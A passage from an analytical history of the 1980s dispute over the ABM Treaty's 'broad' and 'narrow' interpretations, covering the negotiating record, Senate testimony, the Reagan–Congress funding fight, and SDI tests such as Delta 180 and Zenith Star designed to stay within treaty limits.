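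Supporters of the broad view could cite one early Soviet statement. In 1972 Defence Minister Andrei Grechko told Soviet legislators that the treaty placed no limits on "research and experimental work" on missile defence. Taken literally, his remark was false under either interpretation, because nobody doubted that the treaty banned tests of mobile interceptors and radars. He did not mention new technologies, and he was probably describing the freedom to work on fixed systems, much as American defence officials did at the time.

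The two countries' conduct is weaker evidence of how they understood the treaty than their statements are. Neither tested a space-based laser as an ABM weapon, which is consistent with the narrow interpretation. But neither had one ready to test, so they gave up nothing by obeying the ban.

### What Soviet negotiators accepted in 1971 and 1972

Sofaer's third premise came from the drafting history. He argued that Soviet negotiators had repeatedly refused to limit future systems and that the final text left the Soviet Union free to develop and test them. Nitze, who supported him, wrote in October 1985 that the Soviets had resisted American proposals and "only reluctantly agreed" to the limit on deployment.

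The American aim is clear from National Security Decision Memorandum 127, a directive Nixon signed in August 1971. In it, he told his delegation to seek a ban on developing, producing, testing or deploying any mobile ABM system, whether it used interceptors and radars or other devices that performed the same functions. He treated fixed, land-based systems differently because the United States had a secret programme on ground-based lasers, which it wanted to be able to test but was willing to ban from deployment. To keep the programme secret, he forbade the delegates to discuss which technologies they had in mind.

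On 17 August the Americans proposed a ban on mobile interceptors, launchers, radars "or other devices to perform the functions of these components". A separate paragraph banned deploying such devices at fixed sites. Soviet negotiators asked how anyone could limit systems without specifying them. They may have been trying to learn about American research, but the question was reasonable.

The most important exchange took place on 15 September 1971. Karpov had proposed replacing the American list with the phrase "ABM systems and their components", which he said made the reference to "other devices" unnecessary. Sidney Graybeal asked what the phrase covered. According to the American record, Karpov agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components". Nine days later the delegation reported to Washington that the two sides had provisionally agreed on a ban on mobile systems that covered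 future components.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Nitze and Rhinelander argued about this exchange in early 1987. Nitze said that "future" was ambiguous, because Karpov might have meant only improved versions of existing equipment, such as faster rockets. Rhinelander recalled an agreement that covered new technologies. The context supports Rhinelander, because Karpov was explaining why the words "other devices" could be removed, and those words referred to things other than interceptors, launchers or radars.

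The word "currently" entered the draft that December. The Soviet side had wanted to define an ABM system by listing its parts, and the Americans by its function. On 20 December Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, proposed a draft that did both, and the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky asked for words to connect the function with the list. Garthoff reminded him that both sides recognised there could be future systems, and suggested "currently consisting of". Grinevsky told him the next day that the Soviet delegation agreed. He and a colleague said that some of its members had strongly objected to the phrase, which suggests they understood that it would extend the definition to future systems.

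McConnell's staff findings stressed that the Soviet side accepted the phrase only after Garthoff assured it that another part of the treaty would settle the limits on future systems. Garthoff did say this, but he was distinguishing between a definition and an obligation. His assurance left open what the parties could do with a future ABM system, without implying that such a system fell outside the definition.

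Most of the Soviet resistance that Sofaer described concerned fixed sites. In December 1971 Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet delegate, asked why the treaty should ban new devices that would make the permitted defences more efficient. Nitze answered that such devices could make the limit of 100 interceptors meaningless. Shchukin then suggested that neither side would deploy them until both had agreed on limits in the SCC, and this idea became Statement D. The Soviet focus on fixed sites is understandable, because a laser strong enough to destroy a warhead would have filled a large building at the time, and few people expected one in orbit soon.

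Later remarks also suggest that the Soviet side thought the treaty's general terms covered new technologies. On 14 January 1972 Nitze summarised the emerging agreement as being that the sides would not deploy future systems "under Article III and in the light of Article I". Shchukin added that this was also in the light of Article II, which defines an ABM system. In April Grinevsky observed that the new wording of Article III, which banned all ABM systems except those it listed, would ban "other systems" as well.

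By 1987 Sofaer had conceded much of this, writing that the parties believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of all devices based on other physical principles. The concession seriously weakened his first two premises. If a laser counted as an ABM system under Article III's ban on deployment, it is hard to see why it did not count as one under Article V's ban on testing. And if the three articles already banned deployment, Statement D overlapped with them on Sofaer's interpretation too, so the overlap was no reason to prefer his interpretation.

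### What the Senate heard in 1972

Sofaer's fourth premise concerned the evidence the Nixon administration gave the Senate before it approved the treaty. He first said this record fairly consistently supported the broad interpretation. He later withdrew that claim and called the record inconsistent.

The evidence for the broad interpretation consists mainly of what officials left out when they described the treaty. Holmes and Weinrod quoted Secretary of State William Rogers, who wrote in the letter accompanying the treaty that it would not permit "the deployment" of a system made of new kinds of parts, but did not mention development or testing. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, testified that each side could deploy such systems only if the treaty was amended. McConnell's staff findings added that neither man had ever said that testing of new technologies was limited to fixed sites.

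Other witnesses did so directly. Senators asked Defense Secretary Melvin Laird whether the treaty would stop the development of space-based lasers to attack missiles soon after launch. In a written answer, he said the treaty prohibited developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems, but placed "no restrictions" on developing lasers for fixed, land-based systems. When Senator Henry Jackson pressed John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, on mobile lasers, Foster replied that the United States could develop and test future systems "which are fixed and land-based". General Bruce Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, said the same and told the senators the military chiefs had agreed to it.

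Senator James Buckley also understood the treaty this way. He was one of two senators who voted against it, partly because he thought Article V would stop the United States from developing and testing a laser in space.

The Republican staff could call the record mixed only by giving special weight to the President, Rogers and Smith, whom it considered the officials authorised to bind the United States. But none of the three contradicted Laird. Their statements that the treaty banned deployment did not imply that it permitted testing. Laird answered the exact question that later came into dispute, but Sofaer's early studies did not include his answer.

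Still, the hearings show only how American officials understood the treaty. Soviet negotiators did not take part, and nothing Laird told the Senate could bind the Soviet Union. Whether his answer limited later Presidents was a question of American constitutional law, which the Senate and the Reagan administration soon fought over.

### How much of Sofaer's case survives

Sofaer was right that the drafters had left an important rule to inference. No single sentence in the treaty explicitly extends the ban on mobile systems to technologies not yet invented. The Americans had proposed wording that would have done almost exactly that, but they accepted Karpov's more general phrase instead. Rhinelander told Nitze that in about April 1972 the delegation considered reopening the question of future components in Article V and decided against it.

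The "negotiating record" was also weaker evidence than its name suggests. It consisted largely of American cables, instructions and memoranda rather than agreed minutes, so Karpov's crucial assent is recorded in an American's words. Graybeal testified in 1988 that the conversation had been longer and more detailed than the written note, and that Karpov had certainly understood. But he was recalling it almost seventeen years later, and such memories are fallible. Rhinelander, for example, in his talk with Nitze, dated the insertion of "currently" to late 1970, a year too early.

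Nitze's position was the most defensible version of the broad view. He knew what the United States had wanted and had stated the narrow interpretation himself as late as May 1985. But he said that after reviewing the record, he had found nothing that clearly showed the Soviets had agreed to confine new technologies to fixed sites. If they had not, the United States would be observing a limit that did not bind the Soviet Union.

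The other senior American negotiators disagreed with him. Eight members of the 1972 delegation, including Smith, Garthoff and Rhinelander, published a letter in March 1987 saying that the Soviet side had shared their understanding. Both they and the officials who had committed the administration to the broad interpretation were defending their own work. The two governments could also have easily resolved Nitze's worry by putting the narrow interpretation in writing. By the late 1980s Moscow was demanding that Washington confirm that interpretation, but the Reagan administration did not want to be bound by it.

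In May 1987 Sofaer told reporters that his task as a lawyer was to inform the President about "the scope of his discretion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. That was a more modest aim than proving the broad interpretation correct. The ambiguity he found was real, but the Vienna Convention allows other evidence to be used when a treaty's text is ambiguous, and most of that evidence supports the narrow interpretation. The narrow interpretation is very probably what the two governments agreed to in 1972.

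The administration also had a reason to distrust literal readings. Nitze warned McFarlane that Agreed Statement F, read by itself, exempted any radar built to track objects in space. The American case against the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty. If the United States read one sentence in isolation to permit SDI, the Soviet Union could do the same to defend its radar.

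### The rockets that both interpretations may have banned

The broad interpretation was of doubtful use for the weapons the Pentagon hoped to deploy first. These were small rockets, which American officials called kinetic kill vehicles, that would be carried on satellites, home in on a Soviet missile's heat, and destroy the missile by colliding with it. Article V plainly bans testing ABM interceptor missiles in space, and the broad interpretation relaxed that ban only for devices based on other physical principles.

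Nitze considered the rockets to be missiles, and most lawyers who examined the question agreed with him. Article V banned testing them in space if they were ABM missiles, and Article VI banned testing them in an ABM mode if they were some other kind of missile. Harbour listed the ban on space-based interceptors among the points that both camps accepted.

That overstates the agreement. Holmes and Weinrod argued that infrared guidance and destruction by impact made the new rockets fundamentally different from the radar-guided, nuclear-armed interceptors of 1972. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote in a 1987 letter, published by the State Department, that he had "no doubt" they were exotic. Even Rhinelander told Nitze that kinetic energy could properly count as another physical principle.

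The history of the technology supports Nitze. The United States had studied space-based interceptors more than a decade before the treaty, and it was working on infrared-guided interceptors during the negotiations. Weinberger's view also conflicted with the Pentagon's plans for ERIS, a ground-based rocket that would likewise find its target by infrared and destroy it by impact. Defence officials said the treaty allowed the United States to deploy 100 of them at Grand Forks. If such rockets were exotic, Statement D would forbid that deployment.

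Sofaer had warned in his February 1987 memorandum that many of the planned tests would be lawful only if the rockets were not "missiles". In his January 1988 *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State* to Shultz, he described some of the questions as "very close" and his own view as "still uncertain". He also listed the conflicting positions officials had taken. The SDI office classed all the rockets as exotic, but its director, General James Abrahamson, had testified that the space-based rocket was exotic and ERIS was not.

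The Pentagon also had a theory that a single exotic part made the whole system exotic, so that even an ordinary missile in it could be tested in space. Nitze objected that this would make the treaty easy to circumvent. Sofaer was undecided about the theory, but he had decided that the United States must at least discuss the rockets with the Soviet Union in the SCC.

Neither interpretation settled when a device based on new technology counted as an ABM component. Article II describes what makes a missile, launcher or radar an ABM component, but the treaty has no such description for a laser or an infrared sensor. An official who accepted the narrow interpretation still had to decide when an experimental laser became powerful enough to count. Nitze and Rhinelander disagreed about almost everything else in the dispute, but both thought this was the real issue.

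Shortly before, Yevgeny Velikhov, a leading Soviet physicist, had suggested a solution to Nitze. Another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Velikhov proposed limiting a laser's brightness, which depends on its power and how narrowly it concentrates its beam. Research below the limit would be unrestricted. Lasers above it could be tested outdoors on the ground, but not in space. Nitze compared the limit to Statement F's threshold of three million watt-square-metres for radars.

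Nitze held that the treaty did not limit tests of a device until the two sides had agreed to call it a component. Rhinelander preferred what he called a "rule of reason", under which a device that could nearly replace a radar deserved suspicion whether or not anyone had classified it as a component. He thought one American project, an infrared sensor carried on an aircraft, was already close to that point.

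## How the new reading was adopted in Washington and then restrained by Congress

No court could tell the United States what the ABM Treaty meant. The United States and the Soviet Union could rely on an interpretation only if both accepted it, and the SCC only gave them a place to argue. Under the U.S. Constitution, the President negotiates a treaty but needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it. Once the treaty is in force, his officials interpret it whenever they apply it. But Congress controls funding, and senators had approved the ABM Treaty after hearing officials explain what it meant. From 1985 to 1988, the Reagan administration and the Senate fought over whether a president could drop such an explanation on his own.

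### October 1985

A Pentagon lawyer had concluded that the treaty allowed the United States to develop, test and even deploy any ABM system not made of ordinary missiles, launchers and radars. Secretary of State Shultz asked Sofaer, his new legal adviser, to review this conclusion. In the Miller Center's *Abraham D. Sofaer Oral History*, an interview recorded long after he left office, Sofaer said that Shultz asked him for "the scope of the President's power" under the treaty. He compared this to the head of a company asking a lawyer how far the law lets him go. A lawyer asked that question looks for the most permissive answer he can defend. McFarlane, however, told television viewers that the treaty's terms were "very explicit".

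Sofaer recalled studying the negotiating record for six months. But he started the job in June 1985, the week of the TWA Flight 847 hijacking and less than four months before McFarlane's interview, so the six months must include later work. According to other accounts, the study that led to the October conclusion took about two and a half weeks. Sofaer describes consulting only one member of the 1972 delegation, Nitze. Most of the others disagreed with the new reading, which he could have learned from a few telephone calls.

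The declassified record of the decision is sparse. *SDI and Strategic Modernization*, a State Department list of sources for documents it has published, shows that the Senior Arms Control Group, an interagency committee, met on 4 October. Historians found handwritten notes of the meeting but no minutes, so it is unclear what the group decided. McFarlane gave his interview two days after the meeting.

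Reagan had not yet made a formal decision when McFarlane, his national security adviser, announced a new interpretation on television. The President met his advisers to choose an interpretation five days later, on 11 October. In his briefing note for that day, *Meeting With the National Security Planning Group*, McFarlane (1985) told him that "specific decisions are being requested". Sofaer called the early announcement a major blunder, since nobody had prepared Congress, the allies or Moscow. He remembered that Shultz was very upset, and that Richard Burt, a former assistant secretary for European affairs, stormed into his office and accused him of trying to repeal the Ten Commandments of arms control.

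The day after the broadcast, Nitze warned McFarlane against provoking Congress, the allies and the Soviet Union over a freedom that the United States would not need for some time. He wrote that the narrow interpretation was enough for the five-year, $26 billion SDI plan, even if Congress funded it in full. He proposed promising Congress and the allies that the programme would stay within that plan. He also described the law as ambiguous, with a group of lawyers on each side. This fits poorly with Sofaer's memory that he and Nitze had already agreed on the answer and given it to Shultz.

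Objections came quickly. The Soviet government said that the American programme would violate the treaty if carried out. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, complained that the new interpretation would gut the treaty, and many European members of NATO opposed the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. The White House already knew the allies' view that the treaty "should be preserved", which was listed in the slides for the National Security Policy Group meeting on 11 October.

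Reagan's decision that day was a compromise. In a secret directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985), he called a broader interpretation "fully justified" but ordered SDI to keep to its existing plan, which engineers had designed to fit the narrow one. He wrote that this made the treaty's exact limits "moot". Later that month, Shultz publicly announced the same position, that the United States had a right to the broad interpretation but would not use it.

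The formula calmed the allies, but the restraint was only a policy, which the President could change at will. Reagan had also committed to the narrow interpretation only as long as SDI "receives the support needed", which meant money from Congress.

### The attempt to switch in 1987

By early 1987 Defense Secretary Weinberger wanted to use the broad interpretation. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), a note-taker's reconstruction of a discussion on 3 February, records him telling Reagan that SDI's "astonishing success" had made restraint too expensive. He hoped to start deploying rockets in orbit by 1993 or 1994 and wanted to use a coming space test, Delta 181, to find out whether one could hit a missile. Under the narrow interpretation the engineers would have to aim for a near miss. Weinberger suggested that the President might not need to announce the change.

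Reagan, who had promised restraint only while Congress funded SDI, liked the idea. "Why should we go to Congress, just do it?" he asked. Frank Carlucci, his new national security adviser, answered that if they surprised Congress, it could cut SDI's funds. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the arms control agency, agreed. Shultz supported moving to the broad interpretation eventually, but said the current appropriations law already limited the administration to the narrow one.

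Shultz was relying on Sofaer's advice to finish the legal work and hear the Senate's views before the President implemented the broad view. Sofaer warned in *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the “Broad” View* that acting sooner risked "a bipartisan defense of institutional prerogatives". Even Republican senators who liked SDI might object to a president who ignored what officials had told the Senate.

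The discussion leaked within days. According to talking points printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, the leak had made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan simply to restructure the programme. At that meeting, held a week later, the advisers agreed to consult Congress and the allies before any change. In the resulting directive, the White House's *Consultations on the SDI Program*, Reagan also ordered the Pentagon to list, by 30 April, the first tests that would need the broad interpretation.

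Nitze had trouble getting that information. According to the State Department, he told Shultz in late March that the flow of information from the SDI office "has trickled to zero". The physicist Sidney Drell had just told him that neither interpretation would obstruct the necessary work for about ten years. Drell thought that engineers first had to make the interceptor's guidance package about ten times lighter, which was laboratory work, and that early tests in space served to impress the Pentagon and Congress. Nitze's contacts in the SDI programme said the opposite but would not give him the details that might have proved it.

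The broad interpretation may also not have allowed the one test Weinberger kept mentioning. Nitze, in *Broad Interpretation*, pointed out that the government's lawyers had not yet decided whether Delta 181 could lawfully include an interception, since the rocket might count as an ordinary ABM missile. Later that year Weinberger, in *Requirement for a Legal Opinion on the Place of Kinetic Energy Systems*, acknowledged that if the rocket did count as one, both interpretations would ban the test. Sofaer exaggerated when he said in his oral history that "there was nothing to test," but the administration could barely use the right it was fighting hard for.

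Officials disagreed about how strong a claim to make for the new reading. The State Department insisted on calling it "fully justified", which allowed that a reasonable person might prefer the narrow view. The Pentagon called it "the legally correct interpretation", which implied that the narrow view was wrong.

### Nunn's studies and the test money

Democrats had won control of the Senate in November 1986, and Sam Nunn of Georgia became chairman of its Armed Services Committee. The administration had let senators and their staff read the secret negotiating record in a room on Capitol Hill. In speeches on 11, 12 and 13 March 1987, Nunn examined the 1972 Senate hearings, the two governments' later conduct and the negotiating record, and rejected the broad interpretation on all three grounds.

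Nunn's easiest target was a staff memorandum on the Senate hearings that left out testimony supporting the narrow interpretation. Sofaer had cited it to the President and his advisers, and had given it to a House committee, as an unfinished study. Sofaer said in the oral history that an assistant had omitted the passages, that he had published them himself in his 1986 article, and that he had written to Nunn before the speech to admit the memorandum was inadequate. According to Sofaer, Nunn put the letter into the record only after the reporters had left. Even if Sofaer's complaint is fair, Reagan's advisers had heard a wrong account of the hearings while considering the new interpretation.

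According to Sofaer, Nunn made a mistake too. He first argued that what American officials told the Senate was binding on other countries, then dropped the claim within about a month. A foreign government cannot be expected to keep track of American committee hearings, let alone be bound by them. But Nunn did not need this argument to show that the hearings limited the President.

In May 1987 Nunn's committee approved a defence bill that would have let Congress veto missile defence tests that broke the narrow interpretation. The provision became known as Nunn–Levin, after Nunn and Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan. Reagan said he would veto any bill that contained it, the Los Angeles Times reported.

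The law professor David Koplow explained in *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (1989) that the final law allowed SDI money to be spent only on tests whose descriptions the administration had already published. Everyone agreed that those tests fitted the narrow interpretation. Because the law mentioned neither interpretation, Reagan could sign it without giving up his legal claim, and Congress still got the restraint it wanted. A list of approved tests was also easier to enforce than a rule about the treaty's meaning, because officials could not avoid the list by reinterpreting the treaty.

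Sofaer later said he was sure that Nunn would have accepted the broad interpretation if the White House had negotiated with him. He also recalled drafting a recommendation that the President not use the broad interpretation without the Senate's approval. By his account, other officials persuaded Shultz that this advice would undercut the President, so Sofaer moved it from his legal report to a separate document. His advice of February 1987 makes this account credible. His confidence about Nunn is harder to accept, because in January 1988 he told Shultz, in *Handling of Issues Related to SBKKVs*, that he did not believe Nunn would revisit the question with an open mind. He expected Nunn's side to win if the administration sought money to test its rockets in space.

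### When does testimony bind a president?

The dispute over funding was also about the Constitution. In March 1987 Sofaer told two Senate committees that the Senate consents to whatever treaty the two countries actually made, "irrespective of the explanations" it hears from officials. Joseph Biden, chairing the hearing, asked him to repeat this and called it "absolutely staggering". Sofaer later said he had meant only that such explanations do not bind the other country.

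In May he offered a more careful rule, which critics called the Sofaer doctrine. A president must follow an explanation that officials gave the Senate only if it met three tests:

- The Senate generally understood it.
- The officials and senators clearly intended it.
- The Senate relied on it when it approved the treaty.

The administration said that the narrow interpretation failed all three tests. Laird's written answer had given the senators the narrow interpretation, but few of them had discussed the subject. The Justice Department concluded that the point had not been pivotal to the Senate's approval.

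Reliance was the hardest of the three to show. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, so no single explanation could have changed the result. The more popular a treaty was, the harder it was for its supporters to prove they had relied on any one part of the testimony. Senator Buckley had clearly understood the limits on lasers in space, but they were part of his reason for voting against the treaty.

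Eugene Rostow, a law professor who had directed the arms control agency earlier in Reagan's presidency, gave the fullest defence of the President's power to reinterpret treaties in *The Reinterpretation Debate and Constitutional Law* (1989). He argued that presidents interpret and reinterpret treaties every day, and have done so since 1793, when George Washington declared the country neutral in a war between Britain and France. An alliance with France had seemed, at first reading, to forbid neutrality. If Congress disagrees with a president's interpretation, Rostow wrote, it can pass a statute, which the President may veto. He thought the Senate was trying to gain a veto that the Constitution does not give it. He also doubted that anyone could say why 88 senators had voted as they did.

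Rostow denied that there had been a settled narrow interpretation to abandon, and claimed that it first appeared officially in 1979. Laird's written answer of 1972 shows that this is wrong. But Rostow had found that in 1973 John Rhinelander, later a leading defender of the narrow interpretation, told a meeting of lawyers that the treaty banned deploying future ABM systems "(but not the development and testing)". That is true of fixed systems on land, and Rhinelander may have had only those in mind, though he did not say so.

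Koplow, whose article Rostow was answering, had argued that the President and the Senate make a treaty together, so neither can change an accepted meaning alone. He called an interpretation "entrenched" if both had adopted it, and proposed weighing eight factors to decide whether they had. These included what each side told the other before ratification, how the other country understood the treaty, how much the text supported each view, and whether circumstances had changed. This approach is more flexible than Sofaer's three tests but leaves more to argue about. Koplow accepted that the United States might end up with stricter obligations at home than its treaty partner had abroad.

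Nunn also objected on practical grounds. If testimony did not bind the President, he said, senators would have to write every important explanation into their formal consent, and treaties "would sink under their own weight". They would also have to read the entire secret negotiating record in case it contradicted what officials had told them.

An earlier episode shows why both sides felt secure in their positions. In 1974 the Ford administration promised the Senate that it would limit the military use of tear gas and herbicides, although it believed that the treaty on chemical weapons did not require this. Fred Ikle, then director of the arms control agency, was asked whether a later president could drop the promise. He said there would be "no formal legal impediment" but warned of "extremely grave political repercussions". The difference between the two cases favours Nunn, because Ikle was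 describing a policy and Laird was describing the treaty itself. An official who tells the Senate what a treaty prohibits is asking it to approve those prohibitions, and a president who later discards them is acting under a treaty that the Senate did not knowingly approve.

In the funding fight, Congress restrained the broad interpretation through a statute that Reagan signed, which was the remedy Rostow recommended. The Nunn–Levin restriction therefore did not depend on the Sofaer doctrine being wrong.

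### The Senate's condition of 1988

The Senate could press its constitutional claim when the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty arrived for approval in early 1988. Leading Democrats wanted to know whether a president might reinterpret this treaty too. Shultz wrote to Nunn that officials' testimony was "authoritative" and that the Reagan administration would abide by it, but he would not call it binding on future presidents. In March the White House counsel, Arthur Culvahouse, repeated Sofaer's three tests in letters to a Republican senator.

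The senators responded with a condition, first drafted for Biden, on their approval of the INF Treaty. It required the United States to interpret the treaty as the President and the Senate both understood it when the Senate gave its consent, an understanding based partly on the administration's authoritative testimony. The United States could not adopt a different interpretation without a new agreement approved by the Senate or a statute. The Senate adopted the condition by 72 votes to 27 on 26 May 1988 and approved the treaty by 93 to 5 the next day.

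Reagan completed ratification in Moscow on 1 June. Nine days later he wrote to the Senate that the condition could not reduce the President's constitutional powers. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader, replied that Reagan had accepted the condition when he ratified the treaty. Byrd's argument is partly persuasive, because Reagan could have refused to ratify on those terms. But if the Constitution gives a power to the President alone, one president's consent may not bind his successors. Neither side gave way, and Koplow called the result an impasse.

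The condition applied only to the new treaty, so it did not settle what the ABM Treaty meant or whether Laird's testimony bound Reagan. But there would have been little reason for the condition without the ABM dispute, which had nearly delayed a popular treaty on a different class of weapons.

### Effects on the arms talks

The United States never carried out a test that relied on the broad interpretation, but the claim still mattered to Moscow because the Soviet Union could now expect less warning of a test, even while American engineers followed the narrow interpretation. Under the narrow interpretation, a president who wanted to test a laser weapon in orbit had to leave the treaty first, which required six months' notice, whereas the broad one allowed him to just sign an order. Reagan had said in February 1987 that he would like to do so without an announcement.

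The question came up at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. At the end of the talks, Gorbachev insisted that the United States promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for a fixed period, as Reagan recorded in the White House's *Post-Reykjavik Follow-Up*. The period under discussion was ten years. Such a promise would have meant little if Washington could decide for itself that the treaty allowed tests in space.

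The broad interpretation was not the only reason the summit failed. Gorbachev also wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories, which was stricter than the narrow interpretation, so returning to that interpretation would not have satisfied him. The Soviet government had opposed SDI for more than two years before McFarlane's interview.

The interpretation did more damage inside the administration, where it made a compromise harder to prepare. In February 1987 the State Department favoured offering Moscow a definition of ABM components based on measurable limits, such as a laser's power or a rocket's speed. Devices below the limits could be tested freely. Weinberger opposed any talks on what the treaty allowed. For devices based on other physical principles, he thought it prohibited only deployment, so the United States had nothing to negotiate. Shultz complained that officials could not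 prepare to negotiate because they could not discuss the subject among themselves.

Both governments tied the dispute over the ABM Treaty to the START talks on long-range weapons. The Americans would agree to limits on defences only in return for START cuts, while the Soviets would not conclude START until the two governments agreed on what the ABM Treaty permitted. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev told their negotiators to work out a commitment to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972". Each government could interpret those words in its own way, and the dispute remained an obstacle to START until September 1989, when the Soviets dropped their demand that it be settled first.

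Some officials thought the uncertainty was useful. Charles Hill, an aide to Shultz, told Sofaer that the broad interpretation was "worth 5,000 missiles" as pressure on Moscow. Weinberger likewise believed that the Soviet Union would agree to cuts if it thought the United States would keep SDI. SDI as a whole probably did give Washington some leverage, but the new interpretation probably added little to it and created another dispute. Gorbachev did later give up his demand without getting any new limit on missile defence, but by then Congress had been blocking tests under the broad interpretation for almost two years. If fear of those tests had been driving him, he should have conceded in 1986 or 1987, when the danger seemed greatest.

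The United States gave up the claim in July 1993, when the Clinton administration told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the narrow interpretation was correct. The change required no new agreement with Russia and disrupted no tests, because the American programme had followed the narrow interpretation all along.

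## Missile defence tests built to stay just inside the rules

Because the United States kept to the narrow interpretation in practice, SDI's engineers could not test an ABM weapon or sensor in orbit or on an aircraft. To find out whether such devices would work, they usually tested versions that lacked an ability a real ABM component would need, or used targets that were not strategic missiles.

By testing a weapon's parts separately, a country can strain a treaty without openly breaking it. Suppose a weapon in orbit needs a sensor, a guidance computer, an engine and a means of destroying its target. If engineers test each part in a separate experiment, they never test a complete weapon, and each experiment may be lawful. But afterwards they need only a few combined tests before deployment, so the other side gets far less warning than the treaty's drafters intended.

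### The three permitted categories

The Pentagon's rules, set out in the *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), divided permitted work into three categories.

| Category | Permitted work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design and laboratory testing | A large chemical laser, tested under a roof |
| 2 | Field tests of devices that are not ABM components or prototypes of them | An infrared telescope on an aircraft |
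| 3 | Field tests of real ABM components that are fixed on land, at White Sands in New Mexico or Kwajalein in the Pacific | A ground-based interceptor |

Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, set the boundary of Category 1 when he defined "development" for the Senate in 1972. He said the ban began when field testing started on "either a prototype or breadboard model" (an engineer's rough working version). Earlier work was allowed partly because satellites cannot see inside a laboratory. By 1987 the Pentagon mentioned only prototypes when it stated the rule, and the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) uses the same wording. This may have been shorthand, but taken literally it let engineers field-test rough versions of banned components.

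Category 2 caused most of the arguments. A device belonged there only if it could not substitute for an ABM interceptor, launcher or radar and was not tested in an ABM mode, which for an interceptor meant trying to hit a target that flew like a strategic missile. The Pentagon admitted that the treaty left "gray areas". For example, the Pentagon considered the parts of a component unrestricted, but acknowledged that the treaty did not define those parts.

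### Delta 180 and Delta 181

In September 1986 a Delta rocket put two satellites into orbit, and one of them rammed the other. The target was firing its own rocket to imitate a rising Soviet missile.

The treaty banned testing ABM interceptors in space, so the designers deliberately limited the attacking satellite's performance. It flew at no more than 3 kilometres per second, while planners wanted 5 to 10 for a real weapon. It could find the target only because the target broadcast its position and carried a large radar reflector, which made it thousands of times easier to detect. The Pentagon had also set out a lawful purpose for such tests in 1985, when it told Congress that it would limit its experimental space rockets to the performance needed to defend satellites, and that they could lawfully hit "certain orbital targets".

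The low speed and the beacon showed that the satellite could not replace an ABM interceptor. But whether a test is in an ABM mode depends on how the target flies. The interception took place 220 kilometres up, according to the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). A satellite at that height moves at about 7.8 kilometres per second, and an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) near the end of its burn reaches roughly 7. Abrahamson, SDI's director, called the target "analogous to the upper stage of a Soviet ICBM". The Pentagon's best answer was that the target was in orbit. This was true but a weak defence, because the target's speed and acceleration resembled a missile's. The Soviet Union reportedly complained at the next session of the SCC.

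The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University helped to run Delta 180 and several later SDI programmes. *Strategic Defense Initiative*, by Coughlin, Crawford and colleagues, describes the "constant theme" of this work as developing sensors that the SDI office could use in a deployed system. Satellite defence was hardly the main reason for it. The Pentagon answered that compliance depended on what a device could do, whatever its makers hoped to build later.

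The Delta 180 team was also a driving force in Delta 181, according to Dassoulas and Griffin's *The Creation of the Delta 180 Program and Its Follow-ons*. Weinberger had wanted this test to include an interception, but it flew on 8 February 1988 without one. The rocket released 14 objects, including mock warheads, decoys and four small rockets. Its upper stage observed them with infrared, visible-light and ultraviolet sensors, a laser and a radar, and also tracked a research rocket launched from Hawaii.

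Delta 181 raised no serious question under the treaty, because nothing on board could realistically have served as an ABM component. It still collected data on how warheads and decoys look in space, which any missile defence would need. Holmes and Weinrod had complained a year earlier that the narrow interpretation would limit the sensors to observing objects in orbit, when they could have tracked real missiles to intercept them. Giving up that tracking was a real loss, but the engineers still learned a great deal.

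### A sensor that helped a radar

The Airborne Optical Adjunct was a Boeing 767 carrying a three-ton infrared telescope. It was to fly near Kwajalein and observe incoming warheads and decoys from test launches. The Pentagon called it an "adjunct" because Article V banned airborne substitutes for an ABM radar but not devices that only assisted one.

It also argued on technical grounds that the telescope could see only a small patch of sky at once, so it could not search for incoming missiles as quickly as a radar could, and that the aircraft could not stay up as long as an operational one would need to. In 1988 the SDI office told Les Aspin, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, that the device could not continuously track a target that gave it no help.

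The SDI office had earlier described a more capable aircraft that would find targets at long range, track them, tell warheads from decoys and hand them over to a ground radar. Safeguard's long-range radar had done much the same job for the battle-management radar, and nobody called the long-range radar an adjunct. In 1989, a year after the letter to Aspin, the office announced that it was adding the missing ability to track continuously.

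An infrared telescope measures a target's direction but not its distance, while a radar measures both. That was a good reason to say that the telescope could not replace a radar, but the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization was already planning an experiment that would add a laser range-finder to the same aircraft. Each addition could look minor compared with the device the Pentagon had approved before. Together, they were turning an adjunct into something that could do a radar's work. Rhinelander had thought the project was close to violating the treaty even before these additions.

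### A laser that turned too slowly

Zenith Star was a plan to put a laser of at least two megawatts, with a mirror four metres across, into orbit and fire it at rockets. Officials expected the project to cost about $2 billion and the laser to fly in the late 1990s. Article V banned testing a laser in orbit if it could substitute for an ABM interceptor.

The laser would probably have been powerful enough. Its expected brightness, a measure of how much power it could send into a narrow cone, was about 10<sup>18</sup> watts per steradian. Dividing this by the square of the distance gives the power that falls on each square metre of the target. At 500 kilometres that is 4 million watts, or 400 watts per square centimetre. Assuming a missile's skin failed after absorbing 1,000 joules per square centimetre, the laser would need to hold its beam on one spot for two and a half seconds at that distance,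 and for ten seconds at 1,000 kilometres.

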